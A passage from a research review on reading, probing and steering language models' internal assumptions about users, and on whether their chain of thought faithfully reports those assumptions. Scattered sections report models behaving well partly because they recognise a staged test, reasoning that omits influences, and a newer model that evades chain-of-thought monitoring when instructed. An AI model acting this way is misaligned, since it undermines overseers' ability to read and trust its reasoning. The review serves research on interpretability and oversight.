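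The decoder matched the model's revealed belief about the user's gender in 73 percent of conversations and the user's actual gender in 61 percent. A decoder meant to find misreadings should match the model's estimate more often than the facts, as this one did. When asked directly, the model gave the actual gender 56 percent of the time. The decoder also predicted the revealed beliefs better than a linear probe trained on the users' actual gender. The comparison was uneven because the probe had activations from only five tokens, but it had trained on PRISM conversations and the decoder had not.

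These scores don't show how often the model misread its users. The decoder disagreed with the revealed belief in 27 percent of conversations and with the facts in 39 percent. If both figures cover the same conversations, the model could have been wrong about the user's gender in anywhere from 12 to 66 percent of them. Because the decoder errs so often, an output of "male" for a woman's conversation doesn't establish that the model misread her.

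For the 70B model, the decoder gave the user's actual gender 47 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for an open question to the model and 6 percent for a multiple-choice question. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. But random guesses between male and female would be right about half the time, so the direct questions probably scored so low because the model avoided naming either one. The decoder's 47 percent is also no better than chance. The decoder may still have read the model's estimate correctly, but the researchers couldn't check because every follow-up question they tried on the 70B model was too biased to show the model's revealed belief.

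### Why one decoder read well and steered badly

A decoder can also help to change an estimate. To make the model treat a Swiss user as Lebanese, Choi and colleagues ask the decoder where the model thinks the user lives and calculate which small change in the activations would make "Lebanon" a more probable answer. In simplified form, each step is

**h** ← **h** + η ∇ log P(Lebanon | question, **h**),

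where the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the probability rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. After 20 steps, they put the altered activations back into the original model and see what it writes.

The researchers compared two decoders for the 8B model, one that received activations from a single middle layer and one that received them from every layer. Neither was clearly better at reading the user's attributes. When the researchers steered with the all-layer decoder, the model's output usually changed to the intended value. Steering with the single-layer decoder changed that decoder's own answer but changed the model's output much less.

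One explanation is the structure of the network. While generating a reply, a model uses its activations for the user's message at every layer. Editing the middle layer doesn't change the earlier layers, so the original information can still reach the reply through them.

A second possibility is that the decoder relies on a pattern that accompanies the model's estimate but has no effect on the reply. Changing that pattern would change the decoder's output without changing the estimate, just as moving the needle on a fuel gauge does not change the amount of fuel.

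Two other results partly favor the second explanation. The researchers separately identified small groups of 8 to 26 neurons that pushed the model toward treating the user as French, Indian or South Korean. Strengthening these neurons changed what the model wrote, and both decoders' answers changed with it. The single-layer decoder could therefore detect a real change in the estimate even though it was poor at producing one. A third decoder, which received a different set of activations from every layer, also read the estimate well but failed to steer the model, so access to all the layers is not enough for steering.

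Training data also affected how well decoders steered. Decoders trained on the more general questions Pan and colleagues used read attributes from short self-descriptions almost perfectly, but steered much worse than those trained on revealed beliefs. A decoder's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether editing through it will change the reply. Accuracy also doesn't show that one particular set of activations is the model's "true" representation of the user, since decoders given different activations can read the same attribute equally well.

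The steering test was narrow. Choi and colleagues measured the change mainly by having the model write a profile with an entry for the attribute, such as the user's country. This shows that the edit changed what the model wrote when the task required that attribute. A more demanding test would check whether a user the model has been steered to treat as Lebanese also gets an exchange rate in Lebanese pounds when the user hasn't mentioned a country.

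### Steering a model to follow the sender's intent

Kwon's birdhouse pair is one of 60 pairs. Each pair is about a different handmade object and has one sender who wants recognition and one who wants evaluation. Each intent had eight phrasings. The probe was as accurate in the other five models as in Qwen2.5-3B, and a classifier given only the words again scored near chance.

In the main test on Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's accuracy rose from 0.74 at layer 6 to 1.00 at layer 24 of 36. When Kwon deliberately let the wording reveal the answer, its accuracy was already 1.00 at layer 6. The gradual rise in the main test therefore suggests the model computes the intent as it processes the message.

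A probe might reach the same score by detecting explicit requests, since the evaluation messages contained one and the recognition messages did not. Kwon therefore tried a version in which senders who wanted recognition asked the model to celebrate with them and give no notes. The probe still scored about 0.90 or higher in the four models tested, compared with 0.69 for words alone.

Messages that ask for recognition tend to be warmer. A probe that Kwon trained on warm messages and tested on neutral ones scored 0.83 in Qwen-3B but only 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, so the evidence that the probe detects intent rather than warmth is weaker for Llama.

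### How the steering worked

Kwon first tried steering Qwen-3B at layer 24, where the probe was perfect, using the difference between the average activations for the two intents. This failed and tended to increase the unwanted feedback. Kwon then used the probe's weights as the direction and searched for a layer where steering worked. At layer 30, a moderate dose raised the share of replies that respected the wish for recognition from 65 to 82 percent. Doubling the dose raised the share to 98 percent, but tripling the dose made the replies incoherent.

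The same procedure, with a different layer for each model, gave these results for senders who wanted recognition:

| Model | No unrequested feedback, by default | No unrequested feedback, when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The improvement was clear only in the first three models. In the others, which already did well by default, it was within the margin of error. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, which Kwon probed but did not steer, also represented the intent almost perfectly, and its replies followed it 78 percent of the time. Larger models tended to do better, although Mistral-7B outperformed the larger Qwen-14B. All of these models are small by current standards.

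A computer program scored the replies by looking for phrases that offer feedback. To check its scores, Kwon and two independent raters judged 60 replies without knowing which ones came from steered models. By majority vote, steering raised the share of replies that respected the wish for recognition from 71 to 100 percent, so the effect was not an artifact of the program's scoring.

Searching for the best layer can exaggerate a result, because some layer may do well on the test messages by luck. For Qwen-3B and Llama, Kwon therefore chose the layer and dose on half the objects and measured the effect on the other half. Steering still raised the share from 70 to 100 percent in Qwen and from 53 to 87 percent in Llama. Kwon did not run this check on the other four models. Kwon also changed the kind of direction and the layer together, so it is unclear which change made the steering work.

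The models' estimate was already correct, so steering didn't repair a misreading. In Qwen-3B, a plain instruction in the prompt stating the intent worked nearly as well as steering, raising the share to 93 percent. Telling the model only to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45 percent. Kwon suggests that the model treated this as permission to help.

### Overriding an explicit request

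Kwon applied the same edit to messages whose senders had asked for blunt criticism. The share of replies that gave feedback fell from 77 to 7 percent in one of the two smaller Qwen models, from 80 to 12 percent in the other, and from 68 to 42 percent in Llama. An edit strong enough to prevent unwanted criticism could therefore also remove criticism that a sender had asked for.

Kwon concludes that the edit changes the represented intent, which then overrides the request, rather than simply suppressing feedback. To test for simple suppression, Kwon found the direction that best separated replies with feedback from replies without it. Its cosine similarity with the intent direction was only 0.09 to 0.13, close to the 0.01 to 0.09 for random directions.

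This is not decisive, because two very different directions can have the same effect on the output. Later layers may respond to both by holding back feedback. Kwon also acknowledges that the estimate of the feedback direction was noisy. A clearer test would measure behavior unrelated to feedback. For example, if the model now represents the sender as wanting recognition, its reply might also include a question about how they felt when they finished the birdhouse.

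The comparison with random edits is closer than the main results suggest. Kwon steered 24 messages toward each intent and counted how many more replies offered feedback when steered toward evaluation. The learned direction produced a difference of 14 replies in Qwen-3B, and the largest difference among 48 random directions was 13. In Qwen-7B, the figures were 16 and 15. Most random directions had much smaller effects in both models.

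The effect was weaker in longer replies from Qwen-3B. When Kwon allowed 100 tokens instead of 45, the difference fell from 14 to 4, which was smaller than the difference some random directions produced. The model began by acknowledging the achievement and then returned to giving advice. In Qwen-7B the effect remained even when Kwon ignored the first sentence of each reply, so the edit changed more than the opening words in that model.

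Kwon also reports several tests that failed. Probes could distinguish senders who wanted support from those who wanted help, with accuracies of 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 for words alone. But in the two models where Kwon compared the learned direction with random ones, the random directions changed the replies about as much. Kwon switched off individual attention heads, which pass information between tokens, but this did not reveal a single place where the intent was lost.

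Using a success criterion fixed in advance, Kwon also tested whether the intent direction lies closer to the direction that controls the opening words in models that respect the wish for recognition than in models that don't. The test did not separate the two groups. Kwon therefore shows a gap in some models and a way to close it for one pair of intents, but does not explain why some models have the gap and others don't.

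### General-purpose readers of activations

Choi and colleagues had to decide which attributes to train on, and Kwon had to decide which intents to compare. Newer methods aim to read whatever a model currently represents, without a predefined list. If they worked on interpretations of the user, they could reveal a misreading that nobody had thought to look for.

One of these methods is the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations there would alter the activations at the final layer, for the same token and for later ones. They average this over a thousand texts:

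**J** = average of ∂**h**<sub>final</sub>/∂**h**.

Multiplying a new activation by **J** and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to use, now or later, though the model might not write any of them. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "beginner" might appear in the list, but an interpretation such as "wants comfort, not a solution" would be harder to recognize.

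Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of this work by the developer of the Claude models, describes a model's unspoken interpretation of its whole situation as a test. The researchers placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario designed to tempt it into serious misconduct. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model behaved well, but when the researchers suppressed the corresponding patterns, it misbehaved some of the time. Its good behavior therefore seems to have depended partly on recognizing the test, although the suppressed patterns may also have other functions. The experiment involved a correct interpretation rather than a misreading, but it shows that an interpretation can influence a model's conduct without appearing in its output.

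The same work includes an experiment that would suit interpretations of the user. The researchers asked Claude for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, then replaced the internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China". All four answers changed to match. The same swap, made when the model takes a user to be French, would show whether its answers about currency, driving licences and public holidays all depend on that one estimate. Anthropic offers only an observation about users, based on a message mentioning a dangerous dose of medication. While reading it, a model that had only been pretrained seemed to represent the user, whereas the post-trained model represented a warning.

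Activation oracles are decoders with broader training. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the words before or after a passage. In one test, the oracle had to name the user's gender from the activations of a Gemma model. Other researchers had trained that model to answer as though all its users had the same gender and to deny knowing which. The oracle did better than earlier methods of reading activations.

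In this test, the model's belief about gender was fixed by its training. An oracle could detect such a belief and still be unable to tell which of two people the model takes for a woman based on what they wrote. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* asks an oracle whether the model believes it is under evaluation or in ordinary use. That belief is closer to an interpretation formed during a conversation, but it isn't about what a particular user wants.

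An oracle may also reconstruct the user's words from the activations and draw its own conclusion from them. Because it is a copy of the model under study, it would often reach the same conclusion, so a correct answer wouldn't prove that the oracle had read the model's estimate. Karvonen and colleagues addressed this problem by training models on facts about invented people and giving the oracle the activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracles for open models named the right fact about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35 percent. The researchers also report that oracles frequently guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low.

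An oracle that doesn't mention a wish for reassurance may have missed it, so this result is also inconclusive. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between information present in the activations and information an oracle can put into words, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) contains the most direct test of whether a general reader can identify a model's beliefs about its user. Its decoder works from a short list of concepts extracted from the activations, and the researchers fine-tuned it on Choi and colleagues' questions about the model's beliefs. They report that it identifies user attributes accurately. But because the decoder was trained on beliefs about users, this doesn't show that a reader without such training would find them. Attributes such as age or religion are also easier to name than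 a user's purpose. Kwon's paired messages would be suitable for testing whether a general reader can identify a purpose, because the experimenter knows what each sender wants.

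## Asking the model what it assumes about the user

Asking a model what it assumes about the user requires only a prompt, not access to its activations. Cheng and colleagues trace part of social sycophancy to models' estimates that users want validation. They told models to state those estimates before replying, and they call the resulting statements *verbalized assumptions*.

The study used two kinds of prompt. The open-ended prompt tells the model to infer its three most likely "mental models" of the user and give each a name, a description and a probability. The scored prompt asks for a score from 0 to 1, with an explanation, for each dimension on a fixed list. In both cases, the model then writes its reply to the user under a separate heading.

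The list has nine dimensions. Five come from a psychological classification of the kinds of support people seek, and Cheng and colleagues added four that they expected to matter for sycophancy. This table gives GPT-4o's scores for a message from someone who was struggling to explain why their boyfriend had deleted all his photos of them:

| The model's estimate that the user ... | Expected effect on sycophancy | Score |
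|---|---|---|
| wants emotional support | More | 0.85 |
| wants validation | More | 0.8 |
| knows more about the situation than the model | More | 0.7 |
| is right | More | 0.6 |
| wants to belong to a group | More | 0.4 |
| wants company | More | 0.2 |
| wants information and guidance | Less | 0.7 |
| wants an objective view | Less | 0.5 |
| wants practical help | Less | 0.1 |

GPT-4o explained the 0.8 by saying that the user seemed emotionally vulnerable and was probably looking for confirmation, reassurance or support.

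The scores don't have to add up to 1, so a model can give high scores to both emotional support and information. They don't show which of the two will dominate the reply. The form of the question also affects the answer. When given the open-ended prompt, GPT-4o suggested that the user distrusted the boyfriend (0.5), was anxious and overthinking, or was looking for an innocent explanation (0.2). It mentioned validation only when the scored prompt asked about it, so the list in that prompt may draw out an estimate that the model would not otherwise have made.

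### What the models stated

Cheng and colleagues collected statements about six sets of messages. Three sets were personal: requests for advice, messages about conflicts with other people, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every post they used, the poster was in the wrong. The other sets were trivia questions, questions about cancer that contained false beliefs, and WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. They tried nine models, but the smallest could not reliably produce statements in the required format. Most of the analysis relies on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, which newer models have since overtaken.

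"Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the open-ended statements about the personal messages, appearing in 12 to 16 percent of them. For the forum posts, it appeared in 28 percent of GPT-4o's output and 27 percent of Gemini's. The word "validation" appeared in about a quarter of the statements about personal messages and 2 percent of those about WildChat.

So the models don't attribute this wish to everyone. They may also be right about many of the people they attribute it to, since someone who asks a forum whether they behaved badly often hopes to hear that they didn't. The scores are also less one-sided than the phrase counts. For the forum posts, they averaged 0.73 for validation and 0.76 for information and guidance.

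Cheng and colleagues compared the statements with human judgments of 90 messages. For the open-ended prompt, each model produced ten descriptions of the user, and annotators picked the best of the first, fifth and tenth. They picked the first description more than 40 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini.

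For the scored prompt, three people rated each message on the nine dimensions. The researchers measured how well the models agreed with these ratings by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a message that people rated high than to one they rated low. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the three largest models averaged about 0.72. They reached about 0.9 on emotional support but only 0.60 to 0.69 on whether the user wanted an objective view.

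The annotators had not written the messages, so their agreement shows only that large models interpret a message somewhat as an outside reader would.

The researchers also had the three models score eight transcripts from six users who had suffered severe psychological harm in "delusional spirals", long conversations in which a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions. All three models gave higher scores to the dimensions linked with more sycophancy than to the others. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores on those dimensions rose as the conversations went on. Llama's scores fell on both groups of dimensions, possibly because it handles long texts less well.

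In 180 simulated conversations, all three models gave rising estimates that the user wanted emotional support, company and belonging. Estimates that the user wanted validation fell for two models and showed no clear trend for the third, so a growing assumption that the user wants validation can't fully explain a spiral. Because the models were scoring existing transcripts, the results don't establish what the chatbot in each conversation had assumed. The rising estimates may also have been accurate, if the users came to depend on the chatbot for support.

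### Steering with the stated assumptions

When a model's stated assumption was that the user wanted more emotional support, its reply tended to be more validating (correlation 0.62). But the same features of a message could produce both the stated assumption and the reply, so Cheng and colleagues used the model's activations to test whether the assumption itself affects the reply.

They averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens in the user's message and trained linear probes to predict the stated score from this average. They trained 63 probes on two Llama models, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Each probe covered one dimension and used scores from one model. The probes distinguished high scores from low ones with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.85 in the larger Llama and 0.72 to 0.81 in the smaller one.

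The researchers then steered both models by adding α**v** to the activations, where **v** is a probe's list of weights and α ranged from −4 to 4. Another language model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for three kinds of social sycophancy: validation (comforting the user and endorsing their perspective), indirectness (making vague suggestions instead of clear statements), and framing (accepting the premises of the question).

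Strengthening the assumptions linked with sycophancy made replies more validating and more indirect, and weakening them had the opposite effect. Strengthening the assumptions that the user wanted information or practical help made replies less validating and slightly less likely to accept the user's framing. Many of the reported correlations are close to 1, but they are rank correlations, which measure how consistently a rating moves with α, not how far it moves.

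Within this range, steering along the assumption directions lowered a reward model's rating of the replies' overall quality by at most about 10 percent. Steering along directions trained on the sycophancy ratings themselves lowered it by more than half in the worst case. Cheng and colleagues take this difference as a sign that assumptions are an intermediate step between the message and the sycophantic reply. That is plausible, but the assumption directions may also do less damage because they disturb fewer unrelated functions.

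Cheng and colleagues expected one dimension, the assumption that the user wants an objective view, to reduce sycophancy when strengthened. Instead, strengthening it made replies more indirect with nearly every probe. They suggest that a less objective reply is more opinionated and therefore more direct. If so, strengthening the assumption might mean that a forum poster who wants to know whether they were wrong gets a balanced list of considerations and no verdict. The researchers left this dimension out of its group after seeing the result, so the group's later results don't fully test their original prediction.

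The meaning of a direction also depended on which model had supplied the scores. In the smaller Llama, strengthening "wants validation" made replies more validating with all four versions of the probe. But it made replies less indirect when the scores came from GPT-4o or Gemini, and more indirect when they came from Llama itself, so the four versions can't all have captured the same thing.

Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on factual errors. Strengthening the models' assumption that the user wanted objectivity made them more likely to go along with wrong answers to trivia questions and less likely to correct false beliefs about cancer. Cheng and colleagues point out that changing an assumption about the user can't give a model medical knowledge it lacks.

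### The expectation gap

Cheng and colleagues suggest that models overestimate the wish for validation because training on human conversation doesn't prepare them for what people expect from an AI system. To measure the difference in expectations, they asked one group of participants what kind of support the person asking a question was primarily seeking, and another group what kind they would primarily expect if they asked an AI system that question. Participants chose between information, esteem support (such as validation or reassurance) and emotional support (such as comfort).

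| Questions | Esteem or emotional support, asked of a person | Esteem or emotional support, asked of an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 48 questions worded to seek reassurance | 94% | 58% |
| 50 forum posts | 68% | 54% |

Each question in the first set had a counterpart on the same subject, worded to seek information. For example, one user says that a headache is probably nothing and adds "right?", while the other asks which symptoms distinguish a harmless headache from a worrying one. For the information-seeking questions, information was chosen almost as often for an AI system (77 percent) as for a person (80 percent). The gap therefore appeared only when the wording suggested a wish for reassurance.

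The models' average scores for validation were above 0.72, which is closer to what people expected in interactions between humans. An average score isn't directly comparable with a share of participants, so the researchers also counted how often a model scored the dimensions linked with sycophancy higher than the others. They found the same pattern.

In both sets, however, most participants expected reassurance or comfort from an AI system, so a chatbot that treated every such question as a request for facts would also misread many people. The result supports lowering the prior probability that a user wants reassurance, but not setting it to zero.

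The two groups also answered different questions, since one judged what somebody else was seeking and the other said what they themselves would expect to get. Someone might want comfort but expect information because they doubt that a machine can comfort them. Cheng and colleagues avoided much of this problem in a broader comparison. They described the text either as a "message" or as a "user message to an AI" and asked annotators what its writer wanted. Annotators again attributed a stronger wish for information and practical help to people writing to an AI. This supports the idea that the recipient matters, but the 36-point gap in the first set may overstate the effect.

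No one has tested whether training on human conversation causes the models' assumptions. A test would need to compare models trained on different proportions of such conversation. Post-training is another possible cause, because raters may have preferred replies that validated the user.

### Whether the stated assumption shaped the reply

A model's statement about the user can be plausible, and even correct, without describing the estimate that shapes its ordinary replies. Asking for the statement can also change the reply. Cheng and colleagues found that models asked for scores first were at least as socially sycophantic as usual. Once a model has written that the user wants validation, those words are part of the text it continues from, so a question meant to reveal an influence on the reply can create one. Kwon saw a similar problem with the birdhouse messages, where telling a small model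 to consider what the sender was looking for made it offer more unwanted feedback.

Holmov and colleagues avoid this problem by asking their multiple-choice questions separately from the reply. They also vary the wording and layout, since a model's answer can depend on both.

Cheng and colleagues' steering results allow a more direct check. If the model's statement about the user reports the estimate that steering changes, steering should change the statement too. Steering moved the stated score significantly in the expected way for 17 of 27 probes in the larger Llama and only 15 of 36 in the smaller one, although steering along most of the directions had changed the replies. A user who asked such a model what it was assuming could therefore get much the same answer even after the assumption's effect on the reply had changed.

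Probes could predict labels taken from Gemini's and GPT-4o's statements using Llama's activations, although Llama had made no statement. This shows that Llama's activations contain information that other models also use to describe the message, but it doesn't test whether Llama's account of itself matches its internal state. Cheng and colleagues say that their steering doesn't establish a unique internal state, and that the directions may capture language features that accompany an assumption.

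*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) reports a case in which the stated assumption and sycophancy did not change together. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on invented articles, reports and forum threads about the people who use AI. One copy read that most users want to help others, and another read that most users want to exploit others. The researchers then gave the copies 300 requests for advice, using both of Cheng and colleagues' prompts.

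The copy given text about exploitative users was more likely to describe a user as wanting validation and less likely to describe them as wanting objectivity. Yet it was the least sycophantic on all three measures, which suggests that describing a user as wanting validation does not lead directly to a validating reply.

The retrained copy's open-ended descriptions of users suggest a reason. One user asked whether it would be wrong not to help their husband negotiate the price of a car part. The original model described someone who felt unappreciated and wanted balance, while the retrained copy described someone using the task for "emotional leverage". Words about manipulation, deception, coercion or gaining an advantage appeared in 36 percent of the copy's descriptions and at most 8 percent of the other models'. A model might withhold validation from a user it describes as manipulative, so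 the validation score alone doesn't predict the reply. Deliberate retraining may have broken a link between score and reply that holds in ordinary models, but the result shows that the link doesn't always hold.

Kumar and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they asked directly about intent. The retrained copy attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 percent for the other models. Yet its average willingness to help with those requests was 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, not far below the original model's 0.87. It was also more willing than the original model to help with malicious requests, at 0.27 compared with 0.03. Anyone relying on its stated suspicions would have expected it to refuse far more often.

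### Models' reports about themselves

A statement such as "I am assuming that this user wants reassurance" is partly a claim about the model, and models often describe themselves inaccurately. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behavior with what they did. A model's answers about itself scored 0.24 for predicting its behavior, while the average of other models' answers about themselves scored 0.35. Averaging removes some random error, which may explain part of the difference. But each model's answers fitted the other models almost as well as the model itself, so the answers mostly described how AI systems behave in general.

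Studies that borrow methods from personality research also find that models have little self-knowledge. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.09 between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of their behavior. Models that described themselves as wordy didn't reliably write more words. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, for some traits, a model's higher self-ratings generally went with lower scores for the corresponding behavior.

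These studies asked models about their own traits, not about a user, so they don't measure the accuracy of verbalized assumptions. But they show that a model can produce a convincing self-description from general knowledge. A model that has learned that chatbots tend to comfort people could report assuming that the user wants comfort, even if that assumption didn't influence its reply.

### Written reasoning as a report of the interpretation

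Reasoning models write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. These steps may include a remark such as "the user seems anxious, so I should be gentle". A researcher can then read the model's interpretation of the user without asking a question that might change the reply. This works only if the chain of thought is *faithful*, meaning it reflects what shaped the answer.

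Doubts about whether models explain their answers accurately predate today's reasoning models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues planted biases in prompts, for instance by arranging the correct answers to the example questions in a pattern (as recounted in Young's *Lie to Me*, 2026). The biases changed the models' answers, but the written explanations never mentioned them.

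According to Young, Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested reasoning models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. When training with rewards led a model to exploit such hints more, it mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

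Young repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions. One hint said that a Stanford professor believed a certain answer was correct, and another said that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. Both hints suggested a wrong answer. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint 69.7 percent of the time. The rate was 53.9 percent for the professor's opinion and 35.5 percent for the supposed earlier answer.

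The rates depend heavily on how researchers count acknowledgements. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning had relied on the hint. A second method, which first searched for key phrases, put acknowledgement of the professor's opinion at 97.3 percent. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 74.8 percent, almost twice the figure from Anthropic's test. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

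Even when the reasoning mentions an influence, a user who sees only the final answer may never learn of it. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A model's interpretation of the user could be missing from the answer in the same way, although a short answer to a multiple-choice question gives little reason to discuss one.

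These experiments test whether a model's reasoning mentions a hint about the right answer. They show that a chain of thought can omit an influence, but they don't measure how often it omits an interpretation of the user. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also concerns reasoning in general, and reports that models trained to reason at length are usually more faithful than others, though still not entirely so.

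### When the reasoning omits the user

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open reasoning models cues to a user's politics, ethical outlook, egalitarianism, trust in authority, or expertise. In one scenario, the question is about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue suggests that the user is liberal or conservative. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. It appeared in the user's message or in the output of a tool, as it might when a chatbot looks through the user's files.

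The researchers asked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Simply mentioning the cue did not count. If f is the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and r is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision, then

unrecorded tailoring = f(1 − r).

For example, if half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning mentions the decision in 40 percent of those, then 30 percent of all answers follow the preference without mentioning the decision in the reasoning.

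All 15 models recorded the decision in their reasoning less often when they had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it, and less often when the cue came through a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The second gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Failure to understand the cues is an unlikely explanation, because the 11 models that the researchers checked identified the preference correctly more than 80 percent of the time. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

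These findings suggest that written reasoning is least informative where a hidden misreading is most likely, when the model has inferred something about the user that nobody stated. But the test doesn't show that every matching answer depended on the cue. Answers followed the preference in 43 to 58 percent of cases, and each scenario had versions for both sides, so some answers could have matched by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the same model had taken no firm position without the cue.

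The cues revealed the user's preferences accurately, so a model that followed them was right about the user's politics but could still have misjudged their intent. A conservative who asks about the refugee vote may want an argument that supports their view, or may want to know what the other side will say. A record of the decision to tailor the answer would at least let an observer question the assumption that the user wanted a supporting argument. The test had no real users who could say which they wanted.

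Newer models may reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable widely released model, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can detect a model's behavior from its reasoning and other output. Astra can better control what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

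OpenAI says that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. The tests it describes concern sabotage and deliberate underperformance. A model has no obvious reason to conceal an estimate that a user wants reassurance, because the estimate isn't incriminating. The decrease therefore doesn't show that Astra's reasoning mentions such estimates less often. Researchers could check whether it does by repeating Gema and colleagues' test on Astra with access to its full chain of thought.

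## Records of real conversations

Researchers who study logs of ordinary chatbot use, unlike those who run experiments, have to infer what each user wanted. They mostly use language models for this because the collections are so large.

### Failures that drew no complaint

Potts and Sudhof measured how often failures go unmentioned in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users let researchers publish in exchange for free access. They randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, leaving out immediate refusals and conversations marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable.

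To label the conversations, three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) first checked each one for 63 signals, such as "intent missed", "silent assumption" and "user expresses frustration". Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of these signals, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether the exchange had failed and whether the user had reacted.

The study found failures in 62,557 conversations. Of these, 79 percent contained only invisible failures, 12 percent contained only visible ones, and 9 percent contained both. Conversations with only invisible failures made up 49 percent of all conversations in the study.

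Opus also sorted the invisible failures into eight patterns, which can overlap:

| Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user stops writing although the goal is unmet. |
| Silent mismatch | The reply serves a different goal, and neither party remarks on it. |
| Confidence trap | The reply is wrong but sounds certain, and the user accepts it. |
| Drift | The conversation loses touch with the user's original goal. |
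| Death spiral | The chatbot repeats much the same output despite corrections. |
| Contradiction unravel | The chatbot reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging it. |
| Partial recovery | Someone corrects a failure, but part of the goal remains unmet. |
| Mystery failure | The goal is unmet and no other pattern explains why. |

The walkaway was the most common pattern, and the silent mismatch and the confidence trap were also very common. In the silent mismatch and the drift, the chatbot follows its own interpretation of the request. For example, a user might ask for "a retirement speech for my dad", meaning a speech about him, and get one for him to deliver. This is a silent mismatch if the user says nothing. It would be a drift if the first draft was right but later versions filled up with advice about pensions.

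Silent mismatches were especially associated with creative writing, and visible failures with software development. A broken program often produces an error message, but a story looks finished even when it misses the user's purpose.

The 79 percent figure is too high as a measure of how often users let a failure pass, because in 63 percent of the conversations the user wrote only one message and had no chance to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50 percent.

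Some users who seem to leave a conversation without objecting may object in a new one. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) examined WildChat users who had several sessions and found that in 10.7 percent of sessions, the user began by correcting or rewording an instruction from the previous 30 minutes. The earlier transcript could look as if the user had left without objecting, even though they had noticed the problem.

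### The same requests with newer models

The WildChat replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof sent 2,000 of the single-message requests to newer models. They name Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 in the body of the paper, but mention only three models in the abstract. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent with the original replies to under 10 percent, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible.

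The rerun suggests that failures have become rarer, but it can't show how users would react to those that remain, because the people who wrote the requests never saw the new replies. Opus 4.6 also judged its own replies along with those of the other models.

Among the first-stage signals, the share of replies with a silent assumption fell from 15.8 percent in the original conversations to 10.0 percent with Sonnet, and the share in which the model answered without clarifying the request fell from 39.5 to 21.7 percent. Both fell proportionally less than failures did. One explanation is that newer models still guess often but guess correctly more often.

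Both researchers work at a company, Bigspin AI, and Potts is also at Stanford University. In their paper, they recommend that product developers use the eight patterns to monitor failures, so they may have an interest in showing that ordinary monitoring misses most failures. They have published their data and code, so others can check the result.

### Who objects

The invisible share also depends on the users. In a follow-up study of about 27,000 conversations, Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had a model rate each user's skill with AI. The results for the two extremes were:

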